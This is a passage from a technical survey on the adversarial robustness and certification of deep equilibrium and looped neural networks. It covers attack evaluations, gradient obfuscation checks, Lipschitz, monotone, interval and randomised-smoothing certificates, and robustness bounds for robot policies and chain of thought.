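Longer loops look more robust in the last column because the attack's gradients came from the final state and became a poor guide to the intermediate ones. When the researchers computed gradients alongside the forward solver and aimed the attack at intermediate states, the early state's accuracy in the 50-iteration model fell to 12.4 per cent. The final states got slightly less robust with more iterations, although the models were trained separately and their clean accuracy also differed.

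Averaging all the states before decoding was a better defence. In the model trained with unrolled gradients, the averaged state kept at least 47.1 per cent accuracy under every version of PGD, compared with 42.7 per cent for the final state and 29.4 per cent for the early one. Averaging may help because an attack has to disrupt many states at once.

### Comparison with ordinary networks of the same size

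The researchers compared DEQs that used this averaging defence with two conventional image classifiers, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. All four had adversarial training. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes two self-tuning versions of PGD and Square:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.7% | 47.1% | 48.4% |
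| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.2% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

Judged by its worst score, each DEQ is slightly less robust than the conventional network of its size, by 1.4 points and 0.5 points. Yang, Pang and Liu call the DEQs competitive and even slightly stronger in places, but AutoAttack did less damage to both DEQs than ten steps of PGD, when it should have done more. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the DEQs' estimated gradients, which would mean that the AutoAttack scores overstate the DEQs' robustness.

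In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to close this gap. Ordinary adversarial training corrects only the final state, so they computed the training loss at a randomly chosen intermediate state. They also noticed that attacked images usually made the model's predictions less certain. At test time, their method pauses the solver every two iterations and adjusts the image slightly to make the prediction more certain. This changes the loop's input, so it can in principle remove an input error.

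They aimed 144 variants of PGD at the intermediate states, and also ran AutoAttack. The table gives each model's worst score under plain adversarial training and under TRADES, a version that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images:

| Model | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| DEQ | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| DEQ, loss at random states | 48.1% | 49.6% |
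| DEQ, adjusted image | 49.3% | 50.5% |
| DEQ, both methods | 43.8% | 51.5% |

With TRADES, the combined method beat ResNet-18 by 2.4 points, but about half of that lead existed without the new methods, and clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. With plain adversarial training, the same combination gave the worst result in the table. The attacks computed gradients through only a few unrolled updates, so an attack that accounted for the image adjustments might reduce accuracy further.

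Conventional networks have since improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. The best DEQ of this size scores about one point higher, a smaller difference than the choice of training method can make for either kind of network.

### Jacobian regularisation

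As a DEQ trains, its fixed points usually become harder to find. Bai and colleagues countered this by penalizing the state Jacobian $J_z$ at the fixed point. They draw a random vector $\epsilon$ and add a term proportional to $\|\epsilon^{\top} J_z\|^2$ to the training loss. On average, $\|\epsilon^{\top} J_z\|^2$ equals the squared Frobenius norm of $J_z$, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, so reducing it also pushes the spectral radius down.

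With the penalty, the DEQ needed 6 evaluations of its layer to converge on CIFAR-10 instead of 17, and its accuracy fell only from 93.6 to 93.1 per cent. Without the penalty, stopping after 6 evaluations gave an accuracy of 89.1 per cent. Bai and colleagues caution that the penalty only eases the growing instability and that too strong a penalty lowers accuracy.

The penalty could in principle also reduce input sensitivity. In the earlier two-by-two example, the spectral radius is 0.5 but the Frobenius norm is about 10, so the penalty would mainly shrink the large off-diagonal entry that caused the gain of 40. But the penalty doesn't constrain $J_x$, which can change to compensate. Bai and colleagues showed this when they trained tiny one-number DEQs to fit a curve, though they didn't discuss robustness. Stronger penalties made the update flatter in the state, but every model learned almost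 the same curve, so the fixed point remained about as sensitive to the input. Where the curve's slope is −3, for example, a model with $J_z = 0.5$ needs $J_x = -1.5$, and one with $J_z = 0$ needs $J_x = -3$.

Better convergence did not bring robustness in the DEQs that researchers attacked. The ordinary DEQ whose accuracy fell to zero under PGD was trained with Bai and colleagues' recipe. Yang, Pang and Liu raised the penalty to eight times its usual weight in the adversarially trained model whose solver had failed to converge, but the solver still failed and the Square attack still severely reduced accuracy. None of these experiments varied the penalty among adversarially trained models that did converge, which would be a fairer test.

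### How to tell robustness from poor gradients

Extra iterations give a gradient more steps to pass through, and a solver may hide some of those steps from the attacker. Adding iterations can therefore make a loop seem more robust even if its real sensitivity stays the same or grows.

An evaluator should first check whether the solver converges on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. The evaluator can also change the image slightly and compare the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. If the two disagree, the attack needs a better gradient, for example one computed by unrolling the loop.

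Attacks with less information should do less damage. If Square, which uses only the model's outputs, beats the gradient-based PGD, or if attacks computed on a different network beat both, the gradients are probably misleading. More steps should make an attack at least as strong, and a large enough perturbation budget should defeat any model. If the loop starts from a random state, the attacker should average gradients over many starts, a method called expectation over transformation.

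To compare robustness across iteration counts, researchers should attack the model at each count with gradients computed at that count, then test the attacked images at the other counts. If a model running 12 iterations withstands its own attack but fails on images attacked at 4 iterations, the extra iterations have weakened the attack without removing the vulnerability.

Gradient obfuscation can't explain RD-VLA's collapse, because obfuscation makes a model look more robust than it is, and the Gaussian noise tests didn't use gradients.

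### Results since 2024

No one seems to have published a strong-attack evaluation of DEQs themselves in 2025 or 2026. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) redesigns the DEQ so that its gradients are exact, with far fewer function evaluations and no regularisation. This could make such a test easier, because attacks on the redesigned model would no longer depend on approximate gradients.

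*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers whose layers send signals forwards and backwards until the state settles. Without adversarial training, these networks were more robust than a standard convolutional network and a vision transformer, but less robust than adversarially trained networks under PGD and AutoAttack. The attack grew stronger as it covered more time steps, up to about 70, so an attack covering fewer steps would have overstated the networks' robustness.

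Olszowiec and colleagues also report that they previously found vision transformers with a carry loop to be more stable and robust than those with separate layers.

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) introduced the networks with the highest scores, which are made of artificial oscillators. Each neuron is a vector of length 1, and at every step its neighbours and the input image turn it slightly. Although trained only on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, two versions scored 58.9 and 51.6 per cent under AutoAttack with averaged gradients, while an ordinary ResNet-18 and a vision transformer scored zero.

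Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, added a pretraining stage in which the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. This raised the score to 76.6 per cent. Several checks were reassuring, because PGD lowered accuracy more when given more steps and Square lowered it less than AutoAttack did. But attacks computed on a separate ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.6 per cent, which should not have happened if AutoAttack had found the worst perturbations. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the score further. The tests they list do not include attacks on intermediate states, the kind that exposed false robustness in DEQs.

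They also varied the number of steps in each block and the number of components in each oscillator, with the same amount of training:

| Components | Steps | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 65.4% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 92.1% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 5 | 92.1% | 0.02% |

More steps lowered both scores for the two-component network. The four-component networks repeated their updates just as often but had almost no robustness, so repetition can't explain why the two-component network is robust. Habibi and colleagues suggest that oscillators with only two components are too tightly coupled for an attack to move them separately, but have not yet tested this explanation.

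## How can a limit on amplification be proved?

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. The DEQ that scored 80 per cent under PGD scored only 6 per cent under Square. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation below a given size, including those no one has tried. For a fixed-point layer with a simple form, the proof takes a few lines and the bound does not grow with the number of iterations. Transformers are much harder to certify. A certificate for a robot's policy also doesn't limit what happens once the robot starts to move.

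### From a Lipschitz constant to a safe radius

Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 3.0 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", its second choice. The output margin is the difference, 1.2. Suppose also that the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 20 in the infinity norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry. If no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no score changes by more than $20\varepsilon$.

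In the worst case, "cat" falls by $20\varepsilon$ while "dog" rises by the same amount. The two scores can't meet until $40\varepsilon = 1.2$, so any perturbation smaller than 0.03 per pixel value leaves the answer unchanged. This radius is about 7.7/255, which is large enough to cover perturbations of up to 4/255 but slightly too small for 8/255. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) computes the radius the same way, as the margin divided by $2L$. With Euclidean distances the divisor is $\sqrt{2}\,L$, because a change of length $d$ in the list of scores can change the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$.

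*Certified accuracy* at a given budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least as large as the budget. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below this figure. True accuracy under attack may be much higher, because an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

### Why multiplying layer norms is too loose

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its layers. Trinh and colleagues did this for the action head of OpenVLA-OFT. Its first layer has a norm of 22.67 and its last a norm of 0.46. Each of the two residual blocks between them contributes a factor of one plus the norm of its weights, which gives 9.00 and 9.15. The product of these four numbers is 855.8.

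Such a product is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged.

Trinh and colleagues call 855.8 a loose bound and contrast it with the policy's measured ratio of 0.56, but the two are not strictly comparable. The product covers only the action head, which takes a vector of features, while the ratio covers the whole path from camera to action. The product also bounds the effect of the worst possible change, whereas 0.56 is an average under random noise. Finally, to compare the ratio with a Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance, one must divide by the total length of the noise, which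 gives about 0.001 instead of 0.56, as shown earlier. To find out how loose 855.8 is, one would have to search for the change in features that moves the head's output most.

Multiplying norms is even less useful for loops, because the product grows without limit if each iteration has a norm above one. In *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) raise this problem for DEQs, which behave like networks of infinite depth. For a class called monotone DEQs, they prove a bound that depends on the layer's weights but not on the number of iterations.

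### The monotone condition

The proofs concern an equilibrium layer of the form

$$z = s(Wz + Ux + b),$$

where $W$ holds the weights on the state, $U$ the weights on the input, and $b$ a constant. The activation $s$ acts on each number separately, and its slope always lies between 0 and 1. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this requirement, and so does tanh.

One could simply require the norm of $W$ to be below one, which would make the layer a contraction. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, found a weaker requirement that still guarantees exactly one fixed point for every input. For some $m > 0$ and every vector $v$, it requires

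$$v^\top(I - W)\,v \;\ge\; m\,\|v\|^2.$$

Equivalently, $v^\top W v$ is at most $(1-m)\|v\|^2$. The matrix $W$ can scale a difference between two states along its own direction by a factor of at most $1-m$, but this bound doesn't limit how strongly $W$ can reverse or rotate the difference.

For example, a single weight of $W = -5$ satisfies the condition with $m = 6$, although its norm is far above one. With ReLU, $U = 1$ and an input of 6, the fixed point is 1. Plain iteration from 0 alternates between 6 and 0 and never reaches it. If each update instead keeps nine tenths of the previous state, as in the damping described earlier, the state goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.84, 0.936 and so on, converging to 1. Winston and Kolter stress that plain iteration can fail this way, and use damping or faster solvers that provably converge.

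Training often pushes $W$ out of the permitted range. Winston and Kolter prevent this by building $W$ from two unrestricted matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = (1-m)I - A^\top A + B - B^\top.$$

In the product $v^\top W v$, the term with $A$ is never positive and the terms with $B$ cancel, so every choice of $A$ and $B$ satisfies the condition. Conversely, every $W$ that satisfies the condition can be written in this form.

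### The bound on input sensitivity

The same condition limits how far an input error can move the fixed point. Let two inputs differ by $\Delta x$ and their fixed points by $\Delta z$. The values that enter the activation then differ by $\Delta v = W\Delta z + U\Delta x$.

Because the slope of $s$ lies between 0 and 1, each entry of $\Delta z$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $\Delta v$ and is no larger. So $\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i)$ is never negative. Adding this up over all entries and substituting for $\Delta v$ gives

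$$\Delta z^\top (I - W)\,\Delta z \;\le\; \Delta z^\top U \Delta x \;\le\; \|U\|\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta z\|.$$

By the monotone condition, the left side is at least $m\|\Delta z\|^2$. Dividing by $m\|\Delta z\|$ leaves

$$\|\Delta z\| \;\le\; \frac{\|U\|}{m}\,\|\Delta x\|.$$

If the inputs are equal, $\Delta z$ must be zero, so each input has at most one fixed point. Pabbaraju and colleagues first proved this bound by following the steps of a solver. Havens, Araujo and colleagues later derived it from a matrix inequality in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, and their proof is closer to the argument here.

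Unlike the contraction bound, the monotone bound depends on the sign of the feedback. In the earlier one-number loop with $a = -0.5$, the contraction bound was 2, but the true gain was 0.667. For the same loop, $m = 1.5$, so the monotone bound is $1/1.5$, which equals the true gain.

A small layer shows how to get the bound below one. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 3 \\ -3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = I,$$

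with ReLU activations and $b = 0$. The off-diagonal entries cancel in $v^\top W v$, so $m = 0.5$ and the bound is 2. The layer can reach this bound. For the input (1, 0), ReLU sets the second unit to zero, and the first then satisfies $z_1 = 0.5\,z_1 + 1$, which gives $z_1 = 2$.

Reducing the input weights to $U = 0.4\,I$ without changing $W$ lowers the bound to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the layer shrinks every input error by at least a fifth. In general, the bound is at most one when $\|U\| \le m$. Havens and colleagues set $m = 1$ and rescale $U$ to meet this condition. The smaller $U$ also shrinks the correct input, and an output layer that multiplied the state by 10 would bring the overall bound back up to 8.

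The bound holds for exact fixed points and exact weights. If the solver stops within $\tau$ of the fixed point in both runs, the computed states may be up to $2\tau$ further apart than the fixed points are. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) examines the effect of rounding the weights. A rounding error of norm 0.1 in $W$ can lower $m$ by up to 0.1, which would raise the example's bound from 0.8 to 1.

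### Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks

The monotone condition excludes some harmless layers. For example, a layer whose weights are the earlier matrix, with 0.5 on the diagonal and 10 above it, always has exactly one fixed point. The matrix still fails the condition, because it maps (1, 1) to a vector whose component along (1, 1) is 5.5 times as long as (1, 1) itself.

Revay and colleagues widened the condition by using the activation inequality for each unit separately. Since $\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i)$ is never negative for any unit, one can multiply each of these terms by its own positive weight before adding them up. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of these weights, and let the output be $y = Gz$ plus a constant. Revay and colleagues proved that the output has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\gamma$ if some $\Lambda$ makes the matrix

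$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top \Lambda - \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(G^\top G + \Lambda U U^\top \Lambda\right)$$

positive definite, which means that $v^\top M v$ is positive for every non-zero $v$ if $M$ is that matrix. The condition implies

$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \;\ge\; 0,$$

and rearranging the outer terms gives $\|\Delta y\| \le \gamma\|\Delta x\|$.

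For the matrix with the 10, setting $U$ and $G$ to the identity and using weights of 0.05 and 20 proves a limit of 40.1. This uses a version of the condition in which Havens and colleagues also allow zero. The true worst case, with both units active, is also 40.1 to one decimal place. The contraction bound for the same loop was about 223 for the first component alone. The improved proof measures the loop's sensitivity more accurately but doesn't reduce it.

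Like Winston and Kolter, Revay and colleagues construct $W$ so that the condition holds automatically. Training on MNIST took about 15 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 16 for an unrestricted DEQ. An earlier method for ordinary networks, which enforced a similar condition during training, made training almost fifty times slower.

In the earlier table, an attack found sensitivities close to the tighter limits, so those limits were not loose. Tighter limits also reduced the error rate under a single-step attack of Euclidean length 5, from 48.8 per cent for the unrestricted network to 46.4 with a limit of 5, 19.4 with a limit of 1 and 14.4 with a limit of 0.2. Rescaling the scores doesn't make a network more robust, so training under a tight limit must have produced larger margins relative to the network's sensitivity. A single-step attack is weak, so a stronger one would probably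 raise all four error rates.

On photographs of house numbers, a convolutional network with an amplification limit of 2 had an error of 22.8 per cent on unperturbed images, compared with 19.5 per cent for a monotone DEQ. Its largest observed sensitivity was 0.8, compared with 8.3 for the monotone DEQ.

### Limits for changes to every pixel

Euclidean bounds suit perturbations with a small total length, but attacks often change every pixel slightly. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about $55\varepsilon$. A network with a Euclidean constant of 1 could still move its scores by about $55\varepsilon$.

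Jafarpour and colleagues derived a condition directly in the infinity norm. For each row of $W$, add the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries, and call the largest total $\mu$. If $\mu$ is below one, the layer has exactly one fixed point, whose Lipschitz constant in the input is at most

$$\frac{\|U\|_\infty}{1 - \max(\mu, 0)},$$

where $\|U\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $U$. Take, for example,

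$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.3 \\ 0.1 & -4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row totals for $W$ are 0.5 and −3.9, so $\mu = 0.5$. Both rows of $U$ add up to 0.4, and the bound is 0.8. The entry of −4 doesn't raise $\mu$ because a row total includes the diagonal entry with its sign. It includes the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, so the layer with 3 and −3 fails this condition even though it satisfies the monotone condition.

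A bound below one is harder to achieve for images, because each row of $U$ has an entry for every pixel. For a 784-pixel digit, weights of only 0.01 would add up to 7.84. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore add the bound to the training loss as a penalty. A light penalty lowered the bound about a hundredfold on MNIST. Without the penalty, their network classified 97.7 per cent of the digits correctly, about the same as a monotone DEQ.

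Their network also certified more CIFAR-10 photographs than a monotone DEQ, but the comparison favours their network. They converted the monotone DEQ's Euclidean bound into an infinity-norm bound by multiplying it by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 55. Their network was also more accurate under a PGD attack, and that result doesn't depend on the conversion. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) later extended monotone operator theory to norms such as the infinity norm and applied it to recurrent networks.

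### What Lipschitz certificates achieve

Havens and colleagues trained networks with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and calculated their certified accuracy. SLL is a feed-forward network whose layers each have a constant of at most 1, and LBEN is the design by Revay and colleagues. The budgets are Euclidean lengths for the whole image, and the figures are percentages:

| Data and network | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
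|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, monotone DEQ | 88.6 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, LBEN started from the monotone DEQ | 92.7 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 65.4 | 55.5 | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from scratch | 45.1 | 36.1 | 20.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN started from SLL | 65.5 | 56.2 | 38.0 | 12.3 |

These budgets are small. A length of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph changes each pixel value by about 0.65/255, well below the usual attack limit of 8/255. Certification is close to useless without a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Havens and colleagues estimate from a published graph that a DEQ without such a limit reached about 10 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a length of 0.01, no better than guessing among ten classes.

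The fixed point itself seems to contribute little. Any feed-forward network is also an equilibrium layer, because one can stack its layers into a single state in which each part depends only on earlier parts. Havens and colleagues used this fact to convert a trained SLL network into an LBEN, then trained it for another 40 epochs. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. The LBEN trained from scratch did far worse than the feed-forward network.

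### Interval bounds

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every input, including those where the network is steepest, whereas interval bounds apply to one input at a time. They start with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, and calculate the lowest and highest values each unit could then have. The image has a certificate if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

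In a loop, the range of the state depends on itself. Take $z = \text{ReLU}(-0.5\,z + x)$ with $x$ between 2.9 and 3.1. Because the weight is negative, the highest state $h$ depends on the lowest state $l$, and the reverse:

$$h = -0.5\,l + 3.1, \qquad l = -0.5\,h + 2.9.$$

The solution is $l = 1.8$ and $h = 2.2$. The true range is 1.93 to 2.07, about a third as wide. The interval method is looser because it allows the state to be low on one side of the equation and high on the other, even though both sides contain the same state.

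With a weight of −5, the true range is 0.48 to 0.52, but the equations for $l$ and $h$ have several solutions. The only one with $l$ below $h$ gives a range of 0 to 3.1, which is too wide to be useful. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, avoided this problem by restricting the weights of a monotone DEQ. They proved that the interval equations then always have exactly one solution, so a solver can find the bounds the same way it finds the state.

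In *CerDEQ*, Li, Wang and Lin (2022) trained a DEQ with a related method of propagating bounds. At a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, its certified error on CIFAR-10 was 64.72 per cent, so about 35 per cent of the photographs had a certificate. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, fewer than 6 per cent had one. The adversarially trained DEQs in the previous section kept about half of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks tried with the same budget. Some of the difference probably comes from loose proofs, and some may come from attacks that no one has found yet.

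Tighter proofs take more computation. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) describe ReLU exactly with polynomial conditions. With $v = Wz + Ux + b$, these are $z \ge 0$, $z \ge v$ and $z(z - v) = 0$ for each unit. They relax the conditions into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve. Unlike intervals, this keeps the link between the two sides of the equation. But Yang and colleagues point out that certification methods for monotone DEQs scale poorly and depend on a restricted form of layer.

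### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one, and returns the most frequent answer. It works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network.

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker who shifts the image by a length $r$ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $r$. The two clouds overlap heavily if $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, so the probability can't fall far. In the worst case it falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. This stays above one half as long as

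$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. With $p = 0.99$ it is 1.16.

The method's main drawback is the number of runs it needs. Estimating $p$ typically takes more than 10,000 noisy copies, and the DEQ must solve for a new fixed point for each one. When Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024) first applied the method to DEQs, in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, one CIFAR-10 photograph took 12.89 seconds and one larger ImageNet photograph took 88.33 seconds. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs would take about 36 hours.

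Gao and colleagues saved time by starting the solver for each copy from the fixed point of the previous one. Since the copies are similar, a few iterations are enough. But this makes the votes depend on one another, and the proof requires them to be independent. For example, if the solver returned its starting state unchanged, every copy would produce the same vote as the first.

They correct for this by solving a small sample of the copies again from the usual starting state and counting how often the vote changes. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 copies vote for "cat", and the check shows that at most 2 per cent of those votes could be wrong. Only 9,310 then count, and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ drops from 0.82 to 0.74, ignoring sampling error. The method was up to seven times as fast, with almost no loss of certified accuracy.

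This shortcut works best for path-independent loops, which reach the same fixed point from any starting state. For these loops, the check finds no changed votes and the radius stays the same. A loop that keeps its old answer, as TRM did on altered sudokus, would lose most of its certificate.

Smoothing also needs a classifier that gives steady answers under noise, so Gao and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. RD-VLA completes only 14.8 per cent of its tasks at a noise level of 0.2, so smoothing it without retraining would probably achieve little. The certificate also measures perturbations only by their Euclidean length. When every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph may change, a radius of 0.64 guarantees protection only for changes of up to 2.9/255 per value.

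### Why transformers are harder

All the Lipschitz proofs above rely on a fixed matrix $W$, but attention in a transformer computes its weights from the state. It multiplies each token's numbers with those of the other tokens, then takes an average that favours the tokens with the highest products. If two tokens both grow larger, they therefore affect the output through both the weights and the values being averaged.

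Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no single number limits how much it can amplify a change across all inputs. Take three tokens with the values 0, $c$ and $-c$, and let the weight on each be proportional to the exponential of its product with the first token. Because the first token is 0, all three get equal weight and its output is 0. If the first token increases by a tiny amount $\delta$, the weight shifts towards $c$, and the output becomes about $\delta(2c^2 + 1)/3$. The change is therefore multiplied by about 67 when $c = 10$ and 6,667 when $c = 100$. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved the general result in 2021, and proposed a version of attention based on distances that does have a global Lipschitz constant.

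If the tokens' size is bounded, the Lipschitz constant is finite but can still be very large. Normalisation layers impose such a bound, but they are very steep where the values they normalise have almost no spread. The contraction condition by Movahedi and colleagues, $\alpha\lambda < 1$, therefore guarantees contraction for a looped transformer only if a finite $\lambda$ can be established for the whole block. Trinh and colleagues note that certificates are usually loose for models that rely heavily on attention, so they report measured ratios.

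Developers can instead build a transformer from parts with known Lipschitz constants, but this lowers accuracy. In 2025, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with up to 145 million parameters while enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout. With a bound of 10, the largest model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The model's actual sensitivity is surely far lower, because the bound combines the worst cases from every layer, as the product of 855.8 does.

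A related problem is that the solvers for DEQs with more complex layers may not converge. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, redesign DEQs that process an image at several resolutions so that convergence is guaranteed and faster. Guaranteed convergence is a useful first step, but it doesn't by itself give a small bound on the model's response to a change in the input.

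### Policies that act in a loop of their own

A robot policy can contain a second kind of recurrence, a memory that carries over from one observation to the next. Revay and colleagues noted that the contraction behind their networks doesn't depend on the input, so it still holds when the input changes over time. They later built recurrent equilibrium networks, which have a memory and solve an equilibrium layer at each time step. These networks are built so that the effect of the memory's starting state is guaranteed to fade, and the map from the input sequence to the output sequence is guaranteed to satisfy a chosen Lipschitz bound.

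Such a bound treats the observations as given. In practice, each action changes what the robot observes next, and the environment may amplify errors too. Let $q_t$ be a robot's distance from its target, and suppose this distance grows by a tenth at each step unless the robot acts:

$$q_{t+1} = 1.1\,q_t + a_t, \qquad a_t = -k\,(q_t + e),$$

where $e$ is a constant error in the camera's measurement. The policy's Lipschitz constant is $k$. These are the results for different values:

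| $k$ | What happens to the robot |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | moves away from the target by 5 per cent more at each step |
| 0.11 | settles 11 times the camera error away from the target |
| 0.2 | settles 2 times the camera error away |
| 0.6 | settles 1.2 times the camera error away |
| 2.2 | overshoots the target by more at each step |

The policy with the lowest Lipschitz constant fails completely, and the one with a constant of 0.11 amplifies the camera error elevenfold. A limit of 0.1 on this constant would have ruled out every controller that works. In earlier experiments, policies with small Lipschitz bounds withstood noise better, but that result depends on the test environments.

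A proof for the whole system needs a bound on the environment as well. If the distance shrank by half at each step without any action, the environment would multiply a steady action by at most 2. Any policy with a constant below 0.5 would then be safe, because an error would shrink each time it went around the loop. Control theorists call this the small-gain condition. This condition can't hold for any useful policy in the table's environment, because a steady action keeps moving the robot further away.

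Barbara, Wang and Manchester proposed a way around this in 2023. They start from a controller that already stabilises a known system and attach a recurrent equilibrium network to it so that the combined system remains contracting and has a chosen Lipschitz bound. The method requires a good model of the environment. For a robot that handles objects, the environment may have no useful bound, because a gripper that is one millimetre off can miss a cup or knock it over.

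## Under what conditions would more iterations make a model more robust?

More iterations can make a model more robust to input errors if they use information that a single pass doesn't, such as redundancy in the input or a new measurement. They can also help without this information if the loop's first guess is too sensitive to the input, or if its early answers are only slightly favored over the alternatives. Error-correcting decoders can remove an error even though they re-read it at every iteration. The evidence that more iterations make reasoning models more robust is much weaker, and most of it concerns written reasoning.

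### A first guess that overreacts

Huginn and RD-VLA start from a state that does not depend on the input, so their input sensitivity starts at zero. A loop could instead start from a quick guess computed from the input. If that guess moves by $s_0$ for each unit of change in the input, the loop $z_{k+1} = a z_k + b x$ has the sensitivity

$$S_K = a^K s_0 + \frac{b\,(1 - a^K)}{1 - a}.$$

For $a$ between 0 and 1, the sensitivity falls as $K$ increases only if $s_0$ exceeds the limit, $b/(1-a)$. With $s_0 = 5$, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the sensitivity drops from 5 to 2.9 after one iteration, 1.85 after two and 1.06 after four, and approaches 0.8.

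A falling sensitivity is not enough, because this loop also shrinks its response to the correct part of the input. If the input is 3.1 instead of 3, the first guess is 15.5 instead of 15, and the settled answer is 2.48 instead of 2.4. Both are wrong by 3.3 per cent. A useful loop would respond less to noise, $v$, and just as much to the quantity that matters, $u$. For example, the loop

$$z_{k+1} = 0.5\,z_k + 0.5\,u + 0.4\,v, \qquad z_0 = u + 5v,$$

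responds to $u$ with a factor of 1 at every iteration, while its response to $v$ falls from 5 towards 0.8.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, derived a bound of the same form for chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They treat each step as an update that also re-reads the question. Let $\gamma$ and $C$ be the update's Lipschitz constants in the state and in the question, and let $A$ be the most that an input error of size 1 can move the first state. After $K$ steps, the error in the answer is at most

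$$A\gamma^K + \frac{C\,(1 - \gamma^K)}{1 - \gamma}.$$

When $\gamma$ is below one, this bound rises with $K$. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps lower it, but that would require $A$ to exceed $C/(1-\gamma)$. They compute the first state with one update from a blank state, so $A$ can't exceed $C$. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is 1.5 after one step and 1.75 after two, and it approaches 2. Their other conclusion, that even infinitely many steps can leave part of the error, still holds.

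Their experiments do show some improvement. They gave four language models the same questions with differently worded instructions and measured how much the answers varied. The variation fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, then levelled off within the first 16 steps. A rising upper bound is consistent with this decline but can't explain it. The results pool all four models, and the models that write long reasoning also gave the steadiest answers, so some of the decline may come from differences between the models rather than from the extra steps.

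### Answers that start as close calls

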